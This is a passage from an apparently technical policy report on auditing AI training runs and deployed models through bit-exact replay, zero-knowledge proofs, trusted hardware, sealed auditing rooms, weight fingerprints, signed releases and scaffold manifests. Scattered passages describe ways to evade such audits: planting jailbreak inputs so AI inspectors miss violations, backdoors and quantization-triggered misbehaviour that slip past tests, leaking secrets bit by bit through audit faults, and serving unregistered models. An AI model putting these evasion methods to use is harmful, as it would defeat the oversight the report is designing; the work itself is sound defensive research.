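Fixing the order on one machine does not ensure that another machine will produce the same result. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls repeatable results on one machine determinism and matching results across machines reproducibility, and lists the obstacles to reproducibility. Some processors multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple's graphics processors replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed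 produces different numbers on different makes of chip. Ordinary data-loading software also changes the order of the batches when the number of processors changes.

Results also depend on the software version. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the deterministic mode in PyTorch, the most widely used training library, guarantees identical results only for one release on one platform. In this mode, an operation that has no deterministic version stops with an error.

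An auditor can allow for small differences instead of requiring an exact match. In *OVIG*, a committee re-runs parts of the training on its own devices, where honest replays may end in slightly different states. SciCheck sets its tolerance at ten times the largest error the verifying scientist sees when repeating parts of the reference run. For one type of network, whose operations were not exactly repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights had moved in the segment. As a result, Nguyen and colleagues wrongly rejected some honest runs, and in one case accepted a segment in which the cheat computed only 35 of the 50 steps.

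An exact match removes the uncertainty about rounding, but a mismatch still does not prove fraud. Cankaya notes that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and that a cheater could blame every mismatch on such a fault. The two sides would have to measure how often hardware fails by accident and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

### What exact replay costs

The overhead depends on how different the auditor's computers may be from the developer's. It is moderate if both use the same type of processor and the same software. Xia and colleagues found that deterministic software made each training step 13% to 77% longer, with the largest increase for the smallest model on long texts. Computing and storing the commitments added less than 1%. They exactly reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, in fine-tuning runs that adjusted only a small set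 of added weights.

Making exact replay possible on different kinds of hardware slows training far more. The company Gensyn built OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, so that anyone can repeat any step of its pre-training, bit for bit, on an NVIDIA or Apple graphics processor or an ordinary computer processor. Donaghy and colleagues did this by fixing the order of every sum, including those that combine results from different machines. Training was 5.2 times slower than with optimized ordinary software on six machines and 6.8 times slower on one, not counting the time to hash the training state after each step. With the same computing budget, the team could train on far less data than developers of similar models, and OPEN-1B does worse than those models on standard tests.

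Gensyn published the training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, and wants volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run. A complete check would find even a single bad step, which sampling can miss, but it would take a lot of computing. At the original training's speed per processor, one NVIDIA H100 would need about 15 minutes for each step and more than three years for the run. The plan also requires a developer willing to make all of this material public.

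### Whether a large developer could do it

A reader of Cankaya's draft objected on the forum that exact replay demands too much of a large developer. The mathematical libraries, communication between machines, custom code and data pipeline would all have to behave identically, and a single exception would break the match. Hardware makers keep some of this software closed, and any update could undo the work. The reader called this a "stack-wide re-engineering nightmare" and predicted that the slowdown would drive serious work, harmless or not, onto computers outside the scheme.

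Cankaya replied that determinism is already "the norm, not the exception", at least for inference under fixed conditions. The main evidence was Cankaya's own *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which found that outputs were identical whenever the processor type, software, number format and division of work among processors stayed the same. The reader accepted this for inference but maintained that training is harder to reproduce, because it is not deterministic by default and each step depends on the one before.

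An auditor can check samples of a training run even though each step depends on earlier ones. An auditor who has the full training state can start replaying from any point where the developer saved it, as ReplayAudit does. The dependence between steps does mean that the audit needs more storage and computation.

The best evidence for Cankaya on determinism in training comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the large Chinese developer DeepSeek on its models. It describes software that makes pre-training, post-training and inference deterministic from end to end. Most of the nondeterminism arose in computing gradients, where many processor units added to the same total in an unpredictable order. DeepSeek gave each unit its own space in memory and then combined the results in a fixed order. The company says the loss of speed was minimal, though it gives no overall figure. It wanted determinism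 for its own purposes, which were to find bugs, trace sudden jumps in error and keep reinforcement learning stable.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) similarly calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". It describes how engineers reduced the throughput lost to deterministic inference for one model from about 61.5% to 34.35%, and extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. The extension is encouraging for a registry because earlier designs for checking training excluded reinforcement learning.

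The objection is therefore overstated for a developer that repeats its own recent work on its own machines, but it still applies to an outside auditor who arrives years later. DeepSeek's report does not show that someone else could reproduce its training on another cluster. DeepSeek's software also rounds some gradients up or down at random, so a replay would need the same random numbers. Each optimization a developer adds could introduce a new source of variation that someone would have to test for.

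Re-running part of a large model's training also takes a lot of memory. At 14 bytes per weight, the training state of the largest K2-Horizon model takes up about 5.3 TB, enough to fill 66 processors with 80 GB of memory each. An auditor would need a small cluster of the right type of processor, or would have to move parts of the model in and out of memory, which is slower. Software that imitates the original processor might eventually remove the need for matching hardware. Cankaya has built a version for inference with a 4-billion-weight model, but describes it as a proof of concept, not optimized for speed.

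An early audit would avoid much of this because the original cluster would still exist. Data deletions are another reason to audit early. For later audits, the developer should archive the software and record which processors it used and how it divided the work among them.

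## Checking a record without showing it to the auditor

An auditor who replays a training step needs the weights, the optimizer state and the batch, all of which a thief would want. Researchers have proposed three ways to check a registered checkpoint without handing these files over: a mathematical proof, a protected area on a chip, and a guarded room inside the developer's building. All three use the registered commitments to make sure the developer supplies the right files. They differ in cost and in whom each side has to trust.

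| Method | Where the developer's files go | What the auditor receives | What the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | To the auditor | Everything | The auditor's honesty and security |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nowhere; they stay on the developer's machines | A short proof of one agreed statement | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof |
| Trusted execution environment | Into a protected chip, in encrypted form | A result with the chip's signature | The maker of the chip |
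| Sealed auditing room | Into a guarded room on the developer's site | A very short verdict | Their own computers, the guards, and simple parts that both can inspect |

### How a proof ties a hidden file to a commitment

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For a registry, the statement would have two parts:

C = H(salt, w)

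y = f(w, x)

Here C is the registered commitment, w is the hidden weights, and f is a public calculation that gives the result y for an input x, such as a test question. The developer proves that it knows a salt and a set of weights that satisfy both equations. It cannot pass the test with a safer model, because that model's weights would not match C. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies the idea to a model that a company offers as a service. The company publishes a commitment to the weights and sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it.

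The auditor doesn't have to repeat the calculation, because checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two square matrices A and B gives the matrix P. Repeating the multiplication takes n³ steps for matrices with n rows. The auditor can instead pick a random vector r and check whether

A(Br) = Pr

This takes 3n² steps, and a wrong P almost always fails the check. For n = 16,384, the width of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, that is about 5,500 times fewer steps.

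In this example the auditor can see the matrices. To keep them hidden, the developer commits to them and the two sides use a method such as sumcheck. The developer makes a claim about the sum of a long table of hidden numbers. In each round, the auditor replies with a random number, which halves the table left to check. After 23 rounds, a table of eight million entries is reduced to one number, a sum of all the entries with random weights. The developer then proves that this number matches its commitment. Random masks prevent the exchanged values from revealing anything else.

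A registry that expects to use such proofs has to plan for them, because proving that data matches an ordinary hash takes a lot of computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hashing one block with SHA-256 adds about 7,500 constraints, the equations a proof must satisfy. Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs, needs about 75. At the proving speed they assume, showing that 810 GB of weights match a SHA-256 commitment would take 1,024 processors about 26 hours. Developers could avoid this by registering a second commitment from the start, made with a function like Poseidon. Cryptographers have studied such functions for less time than SHA-256, so the second commitment should not replace the first.

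### Testing the finished checkpoint

The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a developer carried out every training step correctly from proofs of a narrower property. For example, a developer could prove that a registered checkpoint refuses to help with weapons without proving anything about how it trained the model. A developer could also prove that it followed the declared recipe exactly and still have produced a dangerous model.

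*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests only the finished checkpoint. The auditor fixes a test and a range of acceptable scores, and then the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the texts for the test after this commitment, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer runs the model on the texts, reports the score and proves that it is correct. The score is normally the model's prediction error, but it could also measure how likely the model is to refuse a harmful request, or how differently it performs on texts about two groups of people.

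Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds on one processor for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes longer, about two minutes per billion weights, but the developer does it only once for each checkpoint. Because the proof covers one pass through the finished model, the time needed to generate it doesn't depend on how long training took.

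These times are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, on artificial inputs of 512 tokens, about a page of text. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers on a fixed scale. The auditor has to know the model's architecture. A thousand short tests of the 13-billion-weight model would take one processor about 36 hours, which is practical. But many tests for dangerous abilities are much longer because the model has to work through a task with tools over many steps.

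Liang and colleagues' method proves nothing about how a model was trained, and a model with a backdoor would pass unless the auditor's texts happened to contain the trigger. But the method could help check a training record indirectly. An auditor who already has a document could ask for proofs of the model's error on it at two registered checkpoints, without seeing either checkpoint. As in the memorization test for training data, a sudden drop in error would suggest that the developer had trained on the document between the two.

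The commitments in this scheme rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. The weights would stay secret, but a developer could then pass off a different model as the one it had originally committed to. Cankaya points to other families of proofs that should withstand quantum computers, though these proofs are larger.

### Proving how the developer trained the model

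A proof of training has to cover every forward pass, every gradient and every update. According to Liang and colleagues, an earlier system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. The first phase of *K2-Horizon*'s pre-training had 450,000 steps. Proving that many steps one after another at Kaizen's speed would take more than 12 years, even for the small classifier. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found replay about 220 times more efficient on a comparable task, but replay requires the developer to trust an auditor with its files.

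Akgül and colleagues reduce the computation needed for the proof by restricting what the developer may change. They use LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The proof must still cover the whole model's computation on the data, but the only weight updates it has to cover are those to A and B.

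Before training, the developer registers the starting model, the dataset and a description of the training program. For each step, it proves that the batch came from the registered dataset, that the update followed the declared rules, and that the step began where the previous one ended. Software then folds the step proofs into one. In tests with sequences of 2,048 tokens, a step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, depending on the rank, and the final proof took less than 200 milliseconds to check. Fine-tuning on 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take 3,125 steps and 15 to 27 hours of proving, though several machines could share the work.

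The auditor can also learn totals without seeing the data. For example, the developer can prove that it used no more than a set number of medical examples in each pass through the dataset. But the proof starts from a public base model and does not cover that model's own training.

The method also replaces ordinary floating-point numbers with whole numbers on a fixed scale, and approximates some functions. This raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2 to 3%. The proof has to tolerate small differences, and Akgül and colleagues warn that a loose tolerance weakens the guarantee. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object, more basically, that proofs of this type verify a different calculation from the one the processors performed.

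### The disagreement about the largest models

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs as far too expensive for the largest training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite that paper's estimate of the overhead as about 500,000 times the cost of training, which would be $50 trillion for a $100 million run. In June 2026, they proposed a protocol that they estimate would add only 2 to 10% to the cost of training, and said that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months.

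The protocol begins with the commitment to the specification, dataset and starting weights, and a proof of one training step on items the auditor picks. At every later step, the training software computes Merkle roots for six intermediate results in each layer of the model and adds them to a hash chain. Meanwhile, a monitor owned by the auditor hashes the traffic between the machines. Without this independent evidence, a developer could prepare a consistent set of commitments for training that never took place.

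The auditor then closes the chain, and random numbers determine which step, which operation within it and which entries of the result to check. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the work on its own processors, and gives the intermediate values to a program that produces the proof. The program confirms that each value belongs under its registered root and recalculates the selected entries from their inputs. If the operation sent data between machines, the program also compares the values with the monitor's record. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 KB and sees neither the values nor the specification.

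The program checks individual entries because the shortcut for checking matrix multiplication is unreliable with floating-point numbers. A(Br) and Pr add up the same quantities in different orders, so rounding could make the shortcut reject an honestly computed result. Checking 4,605 random entries will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects at least 1% of them, but would miss a fault that affects one entry in 10,000 about 63% of the time.

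For a model with 405 billion weights, a full proof of one step would take about seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost about $14,000. The audit that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest would fully prove only ten of 100,000 steps and run thousands of cheaper checks, each covering a small part of another step. The whole audit would cost about $326,000. Most of the 2 to 10% therefore comes from making the training exactly repeatable rather than from the proofs.

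The two estimates differ so much mainly because they assume different amounts of checking. By Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures, proving every operation in a single step would take the same 1,024 processors more than 170 years. Even proving sampled entries in all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the cost of the training. So neither side thinks anyone can prove a large run in full, and the practical question is whether a sample is enough. A sample of proofs can miss a few bad steps, just as a sample of replays can.

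The protocol is better suited to limits on the amount of computation. The developer declares a limit before training, and each proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t−1) + computation in step t, with F(t) ≤ limit

The monitor counts the exchanges between machines, which should reveal extra steps. If the developer trained on α times as much data as it registered, checking the inputs at Q random points would expose it with probability

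P = 1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks would have a 99% chance of catching a developer that had used twice the declared data, and 49 checks would have the same chance of catching one that had used 10% more than declared. The researchers estimate that auditing such a limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The checks would still almost always miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

All of these figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown from exact repeatability on a model with 7 billion weights, but they have not built the full system, and they say their assumed proving speed may be optimistic. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, for a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The team calls this its riskiest milestone and would have to redesign the protocol if it turned out to be impossible.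 They also expect a run of this size to suffer between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors, which nobody can yet tell apart from tampering.

The protocol does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training at several sites, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It would not cover the largest *K2-Horizon* model, both because that is a mixture-of-experts model and because its developers used reinforcement learning. Under the plan, the developer would also keep the weights from only the last 100 steps, which would take 81 TB for a 405-billion-weight model. To check earlier steps, an auditor would have to replay them from older checkpoints.

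### Protected areas on the chip

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that runs a program in isolation and can sign a statement of what it ran. Baker and colleagues describe how two parties who distrust each other could share one. Both inspect the program beforehand, and each encrypts its data so that only that program running on that chip can read it. The developer might supply the checkpoints, and the auditor might supply the tests. The chip returns a signed result, and neither party sees the other's files.

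Keeping the tests secret prevents the developer from preparing for them, but it could also let a hostile auditor use questions designed to reveal the weights a little at a time. Baker and colleagues suggest that the program return only a pass or fail and let the tests run the model without reading individual weights.

The chip runs the ordinary calculation instead of constructing a proof of it, so this approach is easier to use with large models. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, using protected hardware to run confidential safety evaluations.

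Hardware can also certify training while it happens. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, and the startup Mithril Security. The demonstration uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component in most servers. When the machine starts, the module records hashes of the system software. It later adds hashes of the training code, the data and the finished weights. The module combines these hashes in a chain and signs the final value, producing a certificate that links the weights to the code and data. Anyone who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash. Such a certificate could accompany a checkpoint's entry in a registry, and the auditor would not have to replay the training.

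The demonstration covered only fine-tuning, with public data, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No third party had audited it, and it could not detect poisoned data. The module was virtual, and Azure provides it in software, so the certificate depends on Microsoft as well as the hardware makers. A developer cannot get such a certificate for a model it has already trained, although an auditor could replay part of the old run inside a protected chip.

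This method works only if the chip does what its maker promises. Someone who stole the maker's signing keys, or a government that forced the maker to cooperate, could certify training that never happened. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions, and the developer is unusually well placed to do so because the chips are in its own building. Some chips might have to be replaced with more secure ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing, certifying and installing new chips for verification would take six to ten years.

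A regulator and a company in the same country may both trust an American chip maker, but China would have little reason to trust one with evidence about American models, and the United States would have little reason to trust a Chinese chip. Inspecting the chips may not help. Cankaya cites research in which a hidden change to a chip's chemistry altered its behaviour without adding any circuits, which made the change nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also reports that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

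Akgül and colleagues suggest combining a protected chip with a zero-knowledge proof. The chip would certify that the developer ran the approved software, and the proof would certify the numbers. Someone who broke the chip would still be unable to fake the calculation.

### A sealed room in the developer's building

Cankaya proposes a room in which the two sides don't have to trust the same chips. It would hold at least three small groups of computers with different hardware, software and suppliers. The developer's side would trust one group, the inspecting state another, and a third party the last. Every group would receive the same files and do the same work, and nothing would leave the room unless their results agreed.

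An audit would go through these steps:

1. The inspecting state sends in the commitments it wants to check, over a link that carries signals in one direction only.
2. The developer supplies the matching files. If a file is missing or does not match its commitment, the developer has failed the audit.
3. Each group of computers checks the files, repeats the declared calculation and applies the agreed rules.
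4. The groups compare their verdicts. If they disagree, no verdict leaves and the two sides start an investigation.
5. If they agree, a very short message goes to both sides. It might contain only the commitments that the state asked about, or those of the files that broke a rule.

Both sides must trust the parts that control the flow of information, so Cankaya keeps them simple enough to inspect. A splitter that copies signals can be two glass fibres fused together, and a one-way link can have a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other.

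The outgoing message needs more care because the inspecting state's computer could hide information in the message's timing or in slight variations of the light. The developer's equipment therefore converts the message to an electrical signal and retransmits it as new light at a random moment. A splitter returns a copy to the inspecting state's computer, which can confirm that the developer did not alter the message.

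Replaying a large model's training requires powerful processors, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes having a simple, trusted device direct a fast, untrusted processor. The device gives the processor the inputs of a calculation but not the result that the developer claimed, so a compromised processor cannot simply return that result. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the three groups would need about 200 processors in all just to hold the training state.

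The developer could make its own computers disagree whenever the verdict was going to be unfavourable. This would block the verdict but also trigger an investigation, so doing it repeatedly would probably attract suspicion. The inspecting state could abuse the same rule by making its computer fail when a certain secret bit is 1 and work normally when it is 0. This would leak one bit per audit, so 256 audits would be enough to reveal an encryption key. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

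The room has some precedents. Nuclear warhead inspectors have developed sealed systems that analyse secret radiation measurements and show only whether the object passed. But a warhead measurement is much simpler than a training run, and a programmable room has many more places to hide an attack. Cankaya's draft does not settle how to install and power the equipment safely, or whether every data centre needs its own room. A shared room would be easier to guard, but developers would have to send their most valuable files to it.

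The room's main advantage is flexibility. It could run any program both sides approve, including one written years after the training, while a zero-knowledge proof requires a precise mathematical statement. For example, an AI system might read the training data and report whether it contained instructions for making weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that AI systems could do such confidential work within one to four years of its publication in 2025, but says they would need better protection against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its rules. A developer could plant such inputs in its own training data.

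A related objection, from a reader of Cankaya's draft, is that AI inspectors will sometimes accuse honest developers, and a cheat could exploit this by keeping its violations small enough to look like false alarms. After enough false alarms, the inspecting state might stop investigating alarms. The risk is lower for exact replay, where an honest result should match except after a hardware fault, than for questions that call for judgement. Two rival states could reasonably begin by using the room only to check that registered checkpoints follow from one another, and add harder questions once they know how often the inspectors make mistakes.

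## Registering released models and scaffolds, and checking what is running

Showing that each registered checkpoint follows from the previous one helps establish how a developer made a model, but users use a running service. After the last checkpoint, the developer converts the weights into new files and builds a scaffold around them. A registry therefore also needs entries for released versions, and auditors need a way to check whether a server is running one of them.

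### Why one model becomes many files

Developers often quantize a model, which means compressing it by rounding the weights. They also split large models across many files and re-save them in formats that suit different programs. Re-saving can change the order of the weights. For example, one common converter reorders rows in some weight matrices, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe in their paper on *modelDNA*, a tool for tracing a model's origins.

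Other people may then train the model further and publish a complete new set of weights. Some instead publish an adapter, a small file of changes that works only with the original model. Others merge several fine-tuned versions by averaging their weights. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026.

All these files have different digests, even when the models behave alike. It is possible to rearrange a weight file thoroughly without changing the model's answers. A simple layer of a network calculates

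y = W₂ · s(W₁x)

where s applies the same function to each number separately. If P is a matrix that puts rows in a different order, then

y = (W₂Pᵀ) · s(PW₁x)

gives the same result apart from rounding, because Pᵀ undoes the reordering. *FNF* (2026), which presents a method for recognising copied models, points out that a thief could disguise a model this way.

But a very small change in the weights can matter a great deal. Nous-Hermes is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Bin Adil and Aamir found that the two models' weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction, and their tool misclassified Nous-Hermes as a quantized copy of Llama 2. A registry therefore can't treat two models as the same just because their weights are close.

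### Four tests of whether two models are the same

| Test | What the auditor needs | What a match shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact digest | The file and its salt | The file is the registered one | Re-saved and compressed copies fail |
| Link to a parent entry | The parent file and a record of what the developer did to it | The new file came from that parent, if the auditor can repeat the operation | The developer may omit the link or invent one |
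| Weight fingerprint | A sample of both sets of weights | The models probably share an ancestor | It can miss light fine-tuning and cannot detect distillation |
| Behavioural test | Answers, or the probabilities behind them | The models respond alike to the test questions | They may differ on other questions |

A list of permitted models should rely on exact digests, because comparing them requires no judgement. A mismatch shows only that nobody has registered that file, not that the model is dangerous.

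If a registry recorded only digests, every compressed copy of a model would look like an unrelated model, so each entry should also name its parent. C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for labelling digital media, calls such sources "ingredients" in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the new training data. An adapter has the same two but cannot run without the base model.

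Voluntary links between models and their parents are unreliable. Hugging Face has an optional field for naming a model's parent, but nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent. A registry could check many links with little computation. As with mergers, an auditor who has the parent file, the conversion software and its settings can repeat a quantization and compare digests. Some quantization methods use sample texts to decide how to round, so the developer would have to register those texts too. To check a fine-tuned model, the auditor would have to replay some of the training.

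A copy can be unsafe even if it was really derived from a safe model. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, warns of models that appear harmless at full precision but behave badly once quantized, and cites an attack of this general kind that succeeded 88.7% of the time, so whoever approves models should test the exact build that will run.

Weight fingerprints are useful when a link is missing or disputed. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each weight matrix it samples. A fixed rule sets the positions of the blocks, so they are the same in any two models of the same shape. In total, the tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on 13 public models with well-documented histories, the tool identified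 the right parent every time and made no false match in 107 comparisons. The benchmark is small, and the researchers interpret the result as "no errors at this scale".

The same samples can reveal how someone made a merged model. A merger is roughly a weighted sum of its parents, so the samples obey the same equation as the full weights:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, with α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1

Here y is the sample from the merged model and each x is the sample from a parent. For one public model whose author had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the calculation gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. An auditor could use this method to check the shares declared in a registry entry, but would first need to know which parents to test.

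Reordering the weights breaks most of these measurements, though one based on the singular values of the matrices still works. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two weight-based fingerprints were also clearly weaker on some fine-tuned models. Distillation copies no weights, so weight-based fingerprints cannot detect it.

A registry could help resolve disputes over whether one model was copied from another. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs of models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying the model, and no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis. If Huawei had registered its starting weights and early checkpoints, it could have shown them to an auditor and replayed part of the training.

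Behavioural tests are the only option when the auditor can't examine the weights. Most measure how similar two models are, so they don't show which came first. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and the model's descendants inherit much of this increase. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) compared these probabilities and identified the right parent for 74% of the models in 25 small family trees. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in most of the trees. The method requires a list of every fine-tuning task and does not handle merged models. A one-in-four error rate is too high for an accusation, but an auditor could use the result to decide which files to ask for.

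### What signatures on released models show

Publishers of open models can already sign their files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The publisher lists every file in the release, with its digest, in a manifest and signs the manifest. The files can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. Anyone who downloads the release can recompute the digests and check the signature.

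The format works with several kinds of signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a method that doesn't require publishers to keep a key safe for years. The training software proves its identity to Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, so users can check the signature after the certificate expires. A company can also watch the log for models an employee has signed without permission.

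A valid signature shows that someone who controlled a particular identity signed exactly these files. It doesn't show how the publisher trained the model or whether the model is safe. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add fields for the sources of training data and the hardware used. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), proposes signed records of this kind. Signing such a field would make the publisher accountable for the statement but would not prove it true.

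Signing also has to become much more common to be useful. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies showing that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing feature. A registry could require signatures and adopt the existing format. Because that format lists unsalted digests, the registry would have to add salts for private items such as system prompts.

Sharif's document, dated 31 March 2026, proposes a longer chain of five signed records, covering the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment and each answer the model gives. Each record contains a digest of the one before, so a customer could trace an answer back to a commitment to the training data. The record for a quantized copy also gives the rounding error in each layer, because an unusually large error might indicate tampering.

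The chain does not prove that the stated weights produced an answer. A company could hold the signing key for its registered model, run a different model and sign the output. The deployment record can include a statement from a trusted execution environment, but this helps only if the protected chip both runs the model and controls the key. The link from weights to training data is also only a signed claim.

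The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and is not a standard. Its stated expiry date was 2 October 2026, and no second version appears to have replaced it. It relies on elliptic-curve signatures and leaves post-quantum signatures to a later revision.

### How much the scaffold matters

A scaffold has prompts, tools, memory and filters, and may include a retrieval system that looks up documents and a router that sends each request to one of several models. It also has sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token.

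Studies disagree about how much the choice of scaffold affects performance. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault. With those attempts counted as failures, the gap was 14 points. For GPT-5.5 it was 6. One scaffold had different tools from the others, which complicates a comparison of designs but matters less for a registry, since the tools are part of the scaffold.

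*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a much smaller effect in programming. Across 642 tasks, the choice among three scaffolds explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, while the choice of model explained 2.7%. But the scaffold did affect token use. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

Performance improves most when a model that had no scaffold is given a good one, while swapping one competent scaffold for another may change little. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), automatically built scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 0.488 to about 0.76. With the best of them, it beat the larger, unscaffolded GPT-5.4 on all four.

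A safety test result applies to a model in a particular scaffold, so the registry should record which one the testers used. If a developer tests a model without tools and later sells it as an agent, the old result is weak evidence of the product's safety. For models with public weights, users can build stronger scaffolds that nobody registers, so testers should use the best scaffold available to them.

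Some parts of a scaffold affect performance more than others. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the software behind eleven coding agents, describes an experiment that measured each part of an improved scaffold separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 points to the score and tools added 3.3, while the new system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3. This single experiment suggests that registry operators should examine a new kind of memory more closely than a reworded prompt.

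### A manifest for an agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that handles refund requests for an airline. Its manifest might look like this:

| Part | What the company commits to | Changes that need a new entry |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The registry entry of each build, including the small model that screens messages | Any new build |
| Program | The source code and library versions | Any change that lets the agent do something new |
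| System prompt | The template and the rules for filling it in | New goals or weaker restrictions |
| Tools | Descriptions, addresses and permissions, such as refunds of up to $500 | A new tool or a higher limit |
| Memory | The software that saves notes, and how long it keeps them | Longer storage, or sharing between customers |
| Retrieval | The index of airline policies | A new kind of source, such as the open web |
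| Sampling and effort | Temperature, and a limit of 40 steps per request | A higher step limit |
| Filters | The program and its thresholds | Any weakening |
| Router | The rules and the list of models | A new model on the list |

The company salts each item and registers one Merkle root for the whole product, so it can later show an auditor the registered filter settings without revealing the prompt.

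The right-hand column is a compromise. Whenever anything in the manifest changes, the company's software could automatically send the new root to the registry's log, but only the changes listed in the table would need approval. If every edit needed a full entry, a busy company would file dozens a day and nobody would read them. Requiring reports of only important changes would let companies decide for themselves what was important. Because the log commits the company to both the old and the new version, an auditor could later open a sample of the edits that the company had treated as minor. The company could apply urgent repairs, such as a filter against a newly discovered jailbreak, at once and report them to the registry within a day.

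Tools run by other companies are harder to register. The airline's payment service may change its software without telling anyone, and the agent's developer has no access to the code. The developer can still commit to the tool's description and address, and log the tool's replies. An IETF draft on verifying AI agents says that during a long connection, a service dealing with an agent should be able to check the agent's current state, not just its state at the start, because the agent's models, tools and policies can change unpredictably.

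An agent may also write and run its own code, which nobody can register in advance. The developer can instead register the limits on that code, such as which files and websites it can reach and how much it can spend, and log each program as the agent writes it. The code must not be able to call an unregistered model, because the router's list would then not cover every model the system uses. If the agent can rewrite its own prompt or filters, the developer should record those edits in the same log as staff edits.

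A scaffold affects a model mostly through its input text. If the software commits to the complete input of every call, the record will cover the prompt, retrieved documents, memories and tool replies, no matter who changed them. An auditor needs this input anyway to recompute an answer. Filters and routers act outside the model, so the software has to log their decisions separately.

### Recomputing answers with the registered model

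A company could register one model and serve another, perhaps to save money. Some services already differ noticeably from the model they advertise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that offered the open model Kimi K2. Some matched the reference version by only 61 to 72% on a rough measure of how the model used tools.

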